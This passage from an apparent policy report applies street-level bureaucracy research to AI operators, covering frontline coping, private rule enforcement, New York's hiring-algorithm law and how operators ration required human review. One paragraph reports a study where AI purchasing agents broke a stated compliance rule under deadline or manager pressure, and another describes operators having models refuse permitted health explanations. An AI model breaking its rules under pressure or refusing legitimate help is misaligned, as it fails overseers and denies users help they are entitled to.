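| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

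Tummers concludes that most frontline workers move towards clients. The reports about teachers and healthcare professionals support this, but social workers moved away from clients slightly more often than towards them, and police officers most often moved against them. Among both social workers and police officers, more than 60% of the coping was in the two families that Tummers describes as benefiting the worker.

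The percentages appear to be shares of the coping behaviour that researchers reported, not shares of workers or of their time, so they probably overrepresent memorable acts. A researcher will write down that a social worker gave away her own money, but may not notice that she spent five fewer minutes with each of her other clients. Workers may also be more willing to tell an interviewer about working overtime than about spending less time with clients.

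In *Serving Clients When the Server Crashes*, Tummers and Rocco (2015) studied workers who helped Americans sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act while the enrolment systems kept failing. The workers mostly bent rules, worked overtime and collaborated to get people enrolled, and were less inclined to ration their help or apply rules rigidly. One described eighteen-hour days, and some of her colleagues quit.

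But these workers' only job was to help people enrol, and the government had given some of the funding to social-service and legal-aid organisations, which tend to attract people who want to help. A benefits officer who also has to reject applications and investigate fraud might respond differently to the same computer failures.

A newer review, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2025), largely supports Lipsky's emphasis on working conditions. It examined 165 studies and found that most coping behaviours were associated with organisational and environmental factors. Most were not associated with personal factors, which researchers often emphasise. These associations do not prove that changing an organisation would change how its staff behave. The review also added a fourth family of coping behaviours, "moving with clients", in which workers deliberately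 involve clients in delivering the service, for example by working out a plan together.

Lipsky's claim that staff adjust their view of clients also has support. *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2026) reviewed 129 studies of how workers cope mentally. It found that workers showed empathy and compassion, but also cynicism, emotional detachment and "othering", which means treating clients as a different sort of people. The review links these attitudes to how workers behave.

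Most of this research is about jobs with a lot of discretion. *The Impact of Workload on Service Time* (2026) points out that researchers have studied standardised services much less, so it is less clear how staff cope when a procedure leaves them little to decide.

### State agents and citizen agents

For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories that frontline workers told about their own decisions. The workers often described themselves as acting for the person in front of them. The researchers call this the citizen-agent account and contrast it with the state-agent account common in earlier research. In the state-agent account, workers apply the government's rules and use their discretion mainly to make the job easier, safer or more rewarding.

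In the citizen-agent account, a worker first judges the client's character and what the client deserves, then looks for a way to make the rules fit that judgment. A counsellor might spend hours finding an exception for a client who seems to be trying hard, but follow the manual exactly with one who seems dishonest.

The two accounts make different predictions when helping a client takes extra effort. A worker who mainly wants to reduce the workload would stick to the rule. On the citizen-agent account, a worker who thinks the client deserves help would bend it. The insurance helpers who worked eighteen-hour days fit the citizen-agent account better.

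One of Lipsky's examples is the Veterans Administration, which prohibited its hospitals from treating most patients without admitting them but made an exception for people who needed tests or other care before a planned admission. Doctors apparently used this "Pre-Bedcare" category for patients they never expected to admit. When the agency began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's Pre-Bedcare list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. The doctors seem to have been protecting both their patients and their own authority to decide on treatment.

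Lipsky therefore did not think staff depart from rules only to save themselves work. The disagreement is largely about which motive is more typical, and workers' stories can't settle it. They are good evidence of how workers see themselves, but a worker explaining a decision to a researcher has reasons to describe it as an act of conscience. Stories also tend to be about unusual cases, while Lipsky was mostly interested in routine ones.

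Workers who act for citizens are still bound by their official role. Maynard-Moody and Musheno stress that such workers "cannot shed the responsibility that comes with the state-assigned power over others". The Boston clerks could also have said they were acting for the person in front of them, at least when they liked that person.

### Does discretion harm policy or rescue it?

Critics of discretion worry that unelected staff can overturn a democratic decision without anyone noticing, as in Boston. They also worry about bias. Lipsky argued that overworked staff need quick ways to sort people and readily use the prejudices around them to do it. Acting on a prejudice can then produce what looks to the worker like evidence for it. Police who watch young Black people more closely, for example, will arrest more of them.

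Defenders reply that many policies would fail if staff followed them exactly. Police officers who wanted to embarrass a superior have enforced every traffic and parking rule until the public was furious. *Repairing the State*, a study of frontline staff in Punjab, Pakistan, describes how they improvised with one another to keep services running when they lacked equipment, space and workable procedures. The researchers attribute much of this to compassion and kindness, and recommend that governments include such staff in formal policy decisions.

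*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky was right to doubt that modern management could make public services run smoothly. Some commentators disagree and think the dispute is out of date, because managers now control frontline staff through procedures, budgets and surveillance. Managers can track more than they could in 1980, but they still can't tell from a record of three phone calls whether the inspector wanted to reach anyone.

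The political theorist Bernardo Zacka defends discretion but thinks that workers can easily misuse it. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) describes three ways in which the pressures of the job can distort a worker's outlook. Workers can become indifferent to clients, preoccupied with catching cheats, or caregivers. A caregiver who devotes herself to a few clients she pities may have little time left for the rest, a risk that is easy to miss in the coping research, where moving towards clients can look like a plain success. In a piece for Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, Zacka adds that the public bears some of the blame, because the constraints on these workers reflect how much it has chosen to spend on services.

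Some of the disagreement arises because scholars tend to interpret frontline behaviour differently depending on their discipline, as Chang and Brewer (2022) found in a review of the literature. One scholar might describe an unauthorised exception as a failure of control, while another might call it good professional judgement.

Whether discretion does harm also depends on whether other people can see staff using it. In the 1970s New York introduced severe mandatory sentences for drug dealers. Addicts on methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, faced life imprisonment under the law if they occasionally sold a dose. The district attorney Richard Kuh thought this was too harsh, so he charged them with lesser crimes. Like the Boston clerks, he was evading a clear rule written to remove discretion. But newspapers knew what he was doing and praised him in editorials, and legislators who disagreed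 could have objected or changed the law. In Boston, an applicant whose file had gone missing could not tell that a clerk had made a decision.

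## Are businesses comparable to frontline public servants?

Lipsky wrote about people who work for the state, but most AI operators are private companies. The case for applying his theory to these companies depends on how closely their circumstances match a caseworker's, and on studies of other private businesses that carry out public rules.

Much of the comparison holds. The company behind the hiring tool may have a handful of employees and nobody whose job is to interpret a usage policy. It has about as much discretion in applying the phrase "meaningfully review" as a police officer has in applying "keep order". Anthropic can see as little of a recruiter's work as Boston's supervisors could see of a housing inspector's. The company also stands between the developer that wrote the rule and the applicant the rule protects.

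The comparison is weaker for scarcity because an operator, unlike a welfare office, can raise its price, limit its customers or drop a feature that it can't supervise. If it has too few reviewers, that is partly because it chose to sell more than it could review. Its employees have less choice. A recruiter whose manager wants 300 applications sorted by Friday is in much the same position as a caseworker.

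### Customers, suppliers and contracts

Unlike Lipsky's clients, an operator's customers can cancel their subscriptions. This doesn't necessarily protect the people affected by the model. The hiring tool's customer is the employer, who may well prefer a product that rejects 500 people with one click. The applicant has no more choice than a welfare client and brings the operator no revenue. The operator's interests are closer to the user's in a consumer health app, where the user is also the customer, although users may not want to wait for a professional to check an answer.

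An operator can also move a forbidden feature to a developer whose policy permits it, or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A caseworker who dislikes a rule can't switch to another country's law. If the operator did this, a count of violations at the first developer would fall even though the feature was still running.

Businesses also apply a usage policy as part of a commercial contract, while caseworkers apply public law, and people can often appeal their decisions. A rejected job applicant may have rights under employment or data protection law, but has no obvious way to enforce Anthropic's review requirement because they are not a party to the contract.

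### Private businesses that enforce public rules

Swiss vets who inspect their own customers are in a similar position to operators who have to hold their customers to a usage policy. Under a 2004 ordinance on livestock drugs, a vet can sign an agreement with a farmer that allows more liberal dispensing. In return, the vet must visit the farm twice a year, at the farmer's expense, to check how the farmer stores and records the drugs.

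Sager, Thomann and colleagues studied the arrangement in *Street-level bureaucrats and new modes of governance* (2014), using interviews, a survey of vets and official inspection data. Vets made the required visits in only half of cases. When farmers mixed drugs into feed themselves, vets supplied the drugs without the required supervision agreement more than half the time. Interviewees said vets were anxious not to annoy their customers, and a reputation for strictness could put off other farmers nearby. Officials rarely penalised vets who neglected their checks.

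Public inspectors also fell short, inspecting 5.8% of farms a year instead of the required 10%. Sager and colleagues conclude that the private enforcers did slightly worse, but the gap between half of the required visits and 58% of the required inspections is small, and the data did not come from a random sample. At the public inspectors' rate, a given farm would be inspected about once every seventeen years. Even vets who skipped half their visits probably checked farms far more often than that. Operators who apply a usage policy carelessly might likewise prevent more harm than a developer could with its own staff, though nobody has measured this.

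Interviewees mostly blamed the inspectors' shortfall on a lack of money and staff, but only seven of the 22 public vets complained about resources, and better-resourced regions did not consistently perform better. Personal ties also seem to have mattered. The public vets had once been private vets, and they needed their former colleagues' cooperation to get farmers to comply. Developers depend on operators in a different way, because operators pay them.

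*Torn between state and market* (Thomann, Lieberherr and Ingold, 2016) re-examines the Swiss study alongside three others. It argues that private businesses tend to put profit first when a public duty conflicts with profit and oversight is weak. Its clearest example is a US company that ran a welfare-to-work programme, which the original researchers, Dias and Maynard-Moody, called WorkOpts. The company's contract with the city set paid targets of serving at least 1,200 clients a year and placing 10% of them in jobs for at least 90 days. The contract also required individual assessment and coaching, but it tied no payment to them and did not specify how much time they should take.

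WorkOpts concentrated on the paid targets. Its parent company wanted a profit of at least 8%, and the easiest way to achieve it was to spend less time on each client. The contract limited each case manager to 35 clients, but case managers had 70 to 100 and could give each about ten minutes. Many case managers wanted to do the coaching.

Interviews with the case managers alone would have revealed the overworked staff that Lipsky described, while the company's financial accounts would have shown it cutting an expense that nobody paid it to cover. Both descriptions are accurate, because the company's management created the workload and the case managers had to cope with it. The same could easily happen at an operator that promises human review but hires only one reviewer.

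For-profit companies can fulfil some public duties. Yorkshire Water, a private English company, had connected all households in its area to the water supply by 2011, but it kept raising prices faster than inflation. Each new connection presumably added a paying customer, while holding down prices would have cost the company money. This suggests that predictions about which duties AI operators will neglect should consider who pays for each one.

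The evidence for this argument is still limited. Thomann and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the argument, and none of the cases had both strong oversight and a conflict between profit and public duty. They therefore could not tell whether stronger oversight would have solved the problem.

### When public agencies neglect AI rules

Organisations with no profit to protect can also neglect rules about AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched public documents in October and November 2022 to check whether US federal agencies had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. They could verify that the government had implemented fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to submit a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Nearly half had published no inventory of how they used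 AI, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

When agencies were required to publish a document and it was missing, they had not complied. Some agencies may have met other requirements without leaving a public record.

The researchers blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions about who had to comply and what counted as AI. A small business could have the same difficulties. But the audit measured the failures more directly than their causes, and weak enforcement might explain many of the failures equally well. The audit does show that removing the profit motive would not be enough to make organisations comply. The results describe 2022, and Congress has since written the inventory requirement into law.

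### Who is the frontline inside a company?

A welfare office has an obvious frontline, but an operator may never deal with an individual case. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials in Dutch government agencies stopped handling individual cases. Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials sometimes gave women less on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes.

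By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Under a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision automatically, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected. Somebody still had to turn the law into a program and define its vague terms, so Bovens and Zouridis regard system designers, legal staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. An administrative court rejected the way the designers had programmed the rules on travel expenses.

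A later study, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The people who build such systems have discretion "although they never see an individual case". Both studies limit their claims to large agencies that make routine decisions. If-then rules are easiest to automate, and a requirement for "meaningful" review does not have that form.

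At the company behind the hiring tool, the product manager might decide whether a rejection can go out before anyone reads the application. The engineer who writes the system prompt might tell the model how to treat a gap in someone's career. Each makes a single decision that then affects thousands of applicants.

This limits how much of the coping research applies to them. The engineer never meets an applicant, so cannot pity one or dislike another, although a prejudice could still get into the instructions. The engineer's workload doesn't grow with each new application. A launch deadline may have a similar effect to a long queue, but it comes before the first case arrives. A bad decision by the engineer affects every applicant, but it is easier to find and correct than the separate habits of a hundred caseworkers.

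The recruiter who reviews the ranking most closely matches Lipsky's frontline worker, because they judge individual files with too little time. Automation can make this person's discretion harder to see. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite a Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which a computer system recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An operator's log could similarly record that a recruiter approved a ranking but not whether they thought about it. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation instead of simply removing it. Their paper is mainly conceptual, but this argument fits the Dutch cases.

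The model may also be part of the frontline. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) argues that algorithms differ most from frontline officials when a case is new. For example, Facebook banned nudity, then made an exception for breastfeeding after mothers protested in 2008. Its moderators soon had to decide whether a photo counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if the child was older. They could discuss the purpose of the exception before deciding, whereas an image classifier applies the boundary it learned in training and can learn from a mistake only after it has removed the photo.

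This distinction fits the classifiers of 2019 better than today's language models. A model screening applications can read that a candidate spent three years caring for a parent and reason about what that means before ranking anyone. But unless the operator stores the model's conclusion, it won't carry over to the next applicant, while a team of moderators can use one decision as a precedent for later ones.

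Language models can also break rules under pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines AI agents that choose suppliers for a company. The system prompt told them that a state regulation required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. An agent recommended a certified vendor for a routine request, but compliance broke down in many realistic situations, such as when a manager authorised an exception or a user mentioned a deadline. The effect differed between models.

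In the same situations, an overworked official might also give in, but the model has no backlog of cases. Giving it fewer cases would therefore probably not help, though using a different model might. The experiment used a legal rule, and agents might respond differently to a developer's usage policy.

### Rival explanations

An operator that behaves like Lipsky's frontline staff may do so for a different reason. Principal-agent theory, from economics, covers cases where one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, which has its own interests and which the principal can't fully observe. An agent will tend to neglect work that nobody sees or rewards, even if it has plenty of time. WorkOpts fits this theory well, and the city could pay it for each target it met. With AI, however, the operator pays the developer, whose main sanction is to threaten the operator's access.

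The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered another explanation, legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law regulates help to determine what it means. When a law is vague, companies respond with visible structures such as policies, committees and compliance officers. Courts and regulators come to treat those structures as evidence of compliance. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics professionals, applies this account to AI and points out that people inside companies are the first to decide what compliance means.

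The result can be symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the form of a requirement without changing what it does. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns that the growing number of AI committees and review procedures could become symbolic in this way. The hiring tool might have a "reviewed by a human" button that recruiters must click before they can send rejections. If Anthropic came to accept these clicks as proof of meaningful review, operators would in effect have changed the rule.

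Plain evasion is a simpler case, in which the operator understands the rule, expects to gain more by breaking it than it risks losing, and hides the violation.

The explanations overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Main cause of departures | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline coping | Too many cases for the time available | Staff comply more when they have more time per case, even if rewards and oversight stay the same |
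| Principal-agent theory | Different interests and effort that is hard to observe | Operators shift effort to whichever duty the developer starts to measure or reward, even if workloads stay the same |
| Legal endogeneity | Vague rules that companies interpret first | Visible procedures spread without changing decisions, and the developer gradually accepts them as compliance |
| Plain evasion | Expected gains that exceed the expected penalty | Operators conceal their conduct, and clearer wording makes little difference |

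No one has tested these predictions on operators, but two studies of related groups are informative. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) examines how freelancers interpreted clients' policies on using AI. When a policy discouraged AI, the freelancers often thought it allowed more than it did. When a policy encouraged AI, they consistently thought it allowed less. Some of this pattern is inevitable, since a reader can hardly overestimate what a very permissive policy allows. Still, people looking for an excuse would have little reason to underestimate their permissions, so at least some of the errors look like honest misreadings. However, the freelancers had nothing at stake when they interpreted policies for researchers, and an operator with a product to sell may be more inclined to interpret a policy in its own favor.

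In a workshop reported in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners sorted regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They rated human oversight and telling people about AI as high-impact because these help end users. They gave low ratings to technical documentation and formal risk management, which they saw as box-ticking that mainly served auditors and regulators. This suggests that symbolic compliance may be less of a risk for review and disclosure than for paperwork. But these were workshop ratings, and in practice the duties would compete with the rest of the practitioners' work.

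An operator could test the workload explanation fairly easily by halving the number of applications each recruiter reviews and leaving everything else unchanged. It could then measure how long recruiters spend on each file and how often they change the ranking. If they still approved the list at the same speed, lack of time was probably not why they had not read the files.

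## How do operators decide what an unclear rule requires?

Before a recruiter is asked to review a file, someone at the company behind the hiring tool has to decide whether Anthropic's requirements cover the product, which of the policy's categories the use falls into, and what the company must do to comply. The company also has to settle, deliberately or by default, who makes these decisions.

The most important question is whether a rule applies at all, because an operator that thinks it doesn't has no reason to ask what it requires. A lenient reading of "meaningfully review" saves part of the cost of review, but a narrow reading of the policy's scope saves all of it. There is no direct study of how operators decide whether a rule applies, so the best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software. Interviews with software teams offer some clues about who decides.

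### Coverage and category

The answer for the hiring tool has changed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* said the high-risk requirements applied to outputs that were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". The software company sells to employers, and only recruiters see the ranking, so it could plausibly have concluded that human review was not required. A stricter reader could have replied that applicants are members of the public and the ranking determines what happens to them.

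Anthropic's 2026 policy contains no such limit, so a company that relied on the 2025 wording now has a duty it didn't think it had. If nobody there has reread the policy, the company may still be applying the old exemption.

It can be just as hard to decide which category a use falls into. Setting or changing a worker's shifts counts as a high-risk employment use, though a restaurant chain might think of its scheduling software as logistics. An app that coaches people on sleep is harder to classify. Anthropic exempts wellness content, including education on sleep and stress, but treats assessing a mental health condition as medical. Suppose a user writes that they have barely slept for a month and no longer see the point of getting up. Tips about bedtime routines would probably count as wellness content. If the app suggested that the user might be depressed, it would arguably be assessing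 a condition, and a qualified person would then have to review the reply before the user saw it.

The operator can't reliably classify this app from its purpose alone, because the category depends partly on what users type. It could plan for the most serious conversation it expects, which might mean having a clinician available, or it could label the product "wellness" and hope such conversations are rare.

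### Three readings of "meaningfully"

Suppose 500 people apply for a job, the employer can interview 20 of them, and a recruiter needs five minutes to read an application. These invented figures show how much reasonable-sounding readings of the review requirement can differ.

| Reading | What the recruiter does before anyone is rejected | Recruiter's time | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Reads all 500 applications and corrects the ranking | About 42 hours | Every applicant, against a mistake in their own ranking |
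| Middling | Reads the top 40 and a random 40 of the other 460 | Just under 7 hours | Applicants near the top; the rest only against errors common enough to appear in a sample |
| Minimal | Looks over the names and scores, then approves the list | A few minutes | Applicants against an obviously broken ranking; the companies against the charge that nobody looked |

Under the strict reading, each applicant's position is a separate recommendation. This fits the policy's purpose, since Anthropic says the requirements are "meant to protect individuals", and the person ranked 300th is as much an individual as the person ranked third. But it removes most of the time saving the employer paid for. A software company that insisted on this reading could easily lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

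Under the middle reading, the whole list counts as one recommendation, and the recruiter checks whether it is sound. Suppose the model wrongly gave low rankings to 23 strong applicants, or 5% of the 460. A random sample of 40 would include at least one of them almost nine times out of ten, so the recruiter would probably discover that something was wrong. On average, though, the sample would include only two of the 23, and the other 21 would remain excluded unless the recruiter read more files. An operator that chooses this reading also needs to decide what to do when the sample contains a mistake.

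The minimal reading satisfies every part of the requirement that is easy to check. The recruiter has relevant experience, has authority to change the list, and looked at it before the rejections went out. But Anthropic also makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the decision, and a recruiter who has seen only names and scores can't judge that, so the minimal reading is probably not enough. The text doesn't make clear whether the employer must follow the strict reading or can use the middling one.

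Legislators leave companies with similar choices. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI for certain employment decisions to notify employees. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the law leaves the timing, content and delivery of the notice to later rules, which the state had postponed as of June. Employers there have had to give notice for most of a year without official instructions on how to do it.

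### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what companies do when they can decide for themselves whether a rule applies. It covers the same activity as the hiring example, but it is a law, not a usage policy. A city agency enforces it with fines, and it binds employers rather than the companies that make the software. Employers might treat a developer's contract differently.

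The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city without a bias audit, in which an independent auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool.

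New York City's AI hiring law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the tool's ranking of candidates 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, but it would cover that employer's use of the same software if the weights were reversed. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many employers have probably never written them down.

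*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found published audits for 18 employers and notices for 13, and only 11 employers had both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

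This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tools, been waiting for an auditor, or sent their notices by email. Others may never have heard of the law, decided that it didn't cover their software, or hidden an unflattering audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Their sample was also largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

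The researchers also arranged for Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 may not have used such tools, and the employers that chose to reply may not be typical. Still, the replies suggest that the most important decision was whether the law applied at all. Very few employers got as far as considering what a proper audit should contain.

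Some employers that did reach this question appear to have weighed their legal risk instead of interpreting the law. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors reported that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish them. An employer might reasonably fear that a bad result would help someone sue for discrimination. The published results also suggest that employers held back bad ones. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market fall short. The low publication rate therefore probably reflects both honest readings of the law and deliberate evasion, but nobody can tell from employers' websites how much each contributed.

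An employer in New York also has two reasons to say that its recruiters make the final decision. Saying so helps to show that it meets Anthropic's review requirement and that Local Law 144 doesn't apply. Both conclusions may be correct if the recruiters read the files and make up their own minds. But an employer can make the same statement when its recruiters approve the list unread, and then both conclusions are wrong.

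Even employers that accept that the law covers them leave an auditor they choose and pay to decide much of what it means. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Where enforcement stands

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". By DLA Piper's account, DCWP found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which may explain part of the difference. If the agency that enforces the rules can miss this much, a small company might easily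 misread them too.

This comparison probably leaves out the most important group, the employers that wrongly decided the law didn't cover them. A review of published audits can't show how many there are, because employers that publish an audit have usually accepted that the law applies to them. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find these employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Applicants may also not know that an employer used a tool on them.

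Enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, plans to regulate AI largely by enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP, and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

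Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but neither DLA Piper nor the Washington Legal Foundation names an employer that has paid one under this law. The Foundation warns employers not to assume that quiet enforcement means low risk. For the first two years, though, an employer that interpreted the law's coverage narrowly had little reason to reconsider.

### Who reads the policy?

Researchers have interviewed many teams that build products on other companies' models, but they have mostly asked about safety and ethics in general. The closest study, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 16 people who build software on existing models and a survey of another 86. It covers technical failures, such as biased output and data leaks, and few participants worked on safety-critical products.

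Half of the 16 interviewees relied on companies to follow practices that prevent AI failures, which suggests that they left part of the work to the model's supplier. Fourteen tested for failures themselves, and nine worked with colleagues in other roles to reduce failures. But only five described trying to understand information about the model, and Gao and colleagues found that teams often did too little when planning a product and choosing a model. An operator that doesn't think about safety until testing may learn of a review requirement after it has designed a product with no place for a reviewer.

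Operators are fairly reasonable to trust the developer on content rules, because the model partly enforces them, but not on rules that require human review. No one has tested whether operators recognise this difference.

Six interviewees described difficulty interpreting risk management policies. The survey participants largely agreed that this was a problem, rating it 4.01 out of 5 on average. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025, found a similar pattern. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and used more toolkits and guidelines, but often lacked training, support from their organisations and guidance that fitted their product. The hiring company's product manager might therefore know that human oversight matters but not know how many applications a recruiter must open.

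Most of these studies (106 of 161) used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about what they are doing. This is a weakness because practitioners who tell an interviewer that they consult the legal department may do so less often when a launch is late. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also found little or no published research on how widely or how well companies implement safeguards in products built on others' models. It is therefore unclear whether a lawyer, an engineer, the founder or no one usually reads the usage policy.

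A few operators have made some of their practices public. Nexcur's *Anthropic Usage Policy and Commercial Terms Review Log* (2026) records that the small firm committed to checking Anthropic's policy and terms every quarter, partly to catch changes that would affect its promises to clients. This is probably more than most small firms do, but it may still be too infrequent. Anthropic published its latest policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect five weeks later. A firm that did its quarterly check the day before publication could have worked under the new rules for eight weeks before reading them.

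Other teams may learn the rules from a summary. Cornelißen wrote a guide to the new policy for programmers, project managers, product owners and testers. According to the guide, a feature that analyses individual employees' communications needs either consent or another legal basis. Anthropic's rule on tracking people mentions only their consent or agreement. European data protection law allows some uses of personal data without consent, so a team that followed the guide could break Anthropic's rule while believing it was complying. The guide is otherwise careful and quotes the policy directly, but a reader used to one set of rules can easily apply its exceptions to another.

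### Reading a rule too strictly

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and forbid uses that the policy allows. One employer in *Null Compliance* used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, although the law permits them with an audit and notices. This may have been a sensible business decision, since an audit costs money and can produce evidence for a lawsuit. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool, apparently because it thought an unnecessary audit was safer than wrongly skipping a required one.

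The researchers cite older work by Calfee and Craswell on why cautious companies do more than a law requires when its scope is uncertain. The researchers add that companies may want a better reputation than their competitors, and that auditors have an interest in selling audits to companies that don't need them. A compliance consultant could similarly benefit from telling an AI operator that its product is high-risk.

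There is less evidence that operators are too cautious about usage policies. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* warns that subjective views of risk can lead to either excessive restrictions or missing safeguards, but offers no data. Anthropic's 2025 update referred to "back-office and analytical use cases that were already permitted", which suggests that some customers had overlooked the permission, since a developer would otherwise have little reason to restate it. The best evidence is probably the freelancers who underestimated what their clients' permissive AI policies allowed, though they were not applying a developer's policy.

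When operators misjudge a rule, the harm falls mainly on end users. Anthropic exempts explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, so a health app may help a patient understand what their doctor told them without a clinician reviewing each answer. An operator worried about the medical rules might tell the model to refuse any question that mentions a diagnosis. That refusal takes one line in the system prompt, while properly reviewing 500 job applications takes a recruiter a week. The same operator could therefore save money by applying the medical rules too strictly and by skimping on the review of job applications.

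Excessive caution is also harder for a developer to notice than a forbidden feature, whose traffic the developer may be able to examine and whose victims may complain. When an operator never builds a permitted feature, there is no traffic to examine and no one complains, and the patient who gets a refusal will probably assume that the model can't answer.

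## What happens to required human review when there is too much to review?

An operator that agrees to provide human review still needs enough people to do it. Suppose a staffing agency uses the hiring tool on 2,000 applicants a day and has four reviewers, who can each spend six hours a day on reviews. Together they have 24 hours, or about 43 seconds for each recommendation. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can check 288 applicants a day, or about 14%.

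These figures are invented, but five minutes is realistic for some work. In a simulation described in *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. Many AI products also depend on human checkers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 AI systems in use relied primarily on human evaluation.

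*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each review takes, and C is the time reviewers have. The agency needs 10,000 minutes of review a day, but its reviewers have only 1,440. It would have to employ 28 reviewers, or 56 if the number of applicants doubled. If it doesn't hire them, it has to ration review.

| Response | At 2,000 applicants a day | At 4,000 a day, same four reviewers |
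|---|---|---|
| Shorter checks | 43 seconds each | 22 seconds each |
| Sampling | 288 full checks; 1,712 applicants unchecked | 288 full checks; 3,712 unchecked |
| Queue | 1,712 more applicants waiting every day | 3,712 more every day |
| Less qualified reviewers | 24 cheaper people to hire | 52 to hire |
| Approval by default | 1,712 recommendations take effect because nobody objected in time | 3,712 take effect |

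Only the queue clearly complies with Anthropic's rule, because nobody acts on a recommendation before someone has reviewed it. But after one working week the queue would hold 8,560 applicants, about six weeks' work for the four reviewers, so the agency would soon need another solution. Sampling and default approval both let decisions take effect without review, which breaks the rule unless a whole list counts as one recommendation. Using cheaper reviewers breaks it if they lack the training or experience to judge the output. Whether shorter checks comply is the hardest to determine, because Anthropic sets no minimum review time.

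Rationing review can also make its effects hard to see. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch every error in the 288 cases they check each day. With 2,000 applicants a day, there are 100 errors, and reviewers catch about 14 and miss about 86. With 4,000 a day, there are 200 errors, and they still catch about 14 but miss about 186. A manager who looked only at the number of corrections would not see that missed errors had more than doubled.

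No study seems to have measured how operators ration the review that a usage policy requires. The evidence comes from experiments on people who check AI output and from deployed products where something other than a usage policy required review.

### What people miss in under a minute

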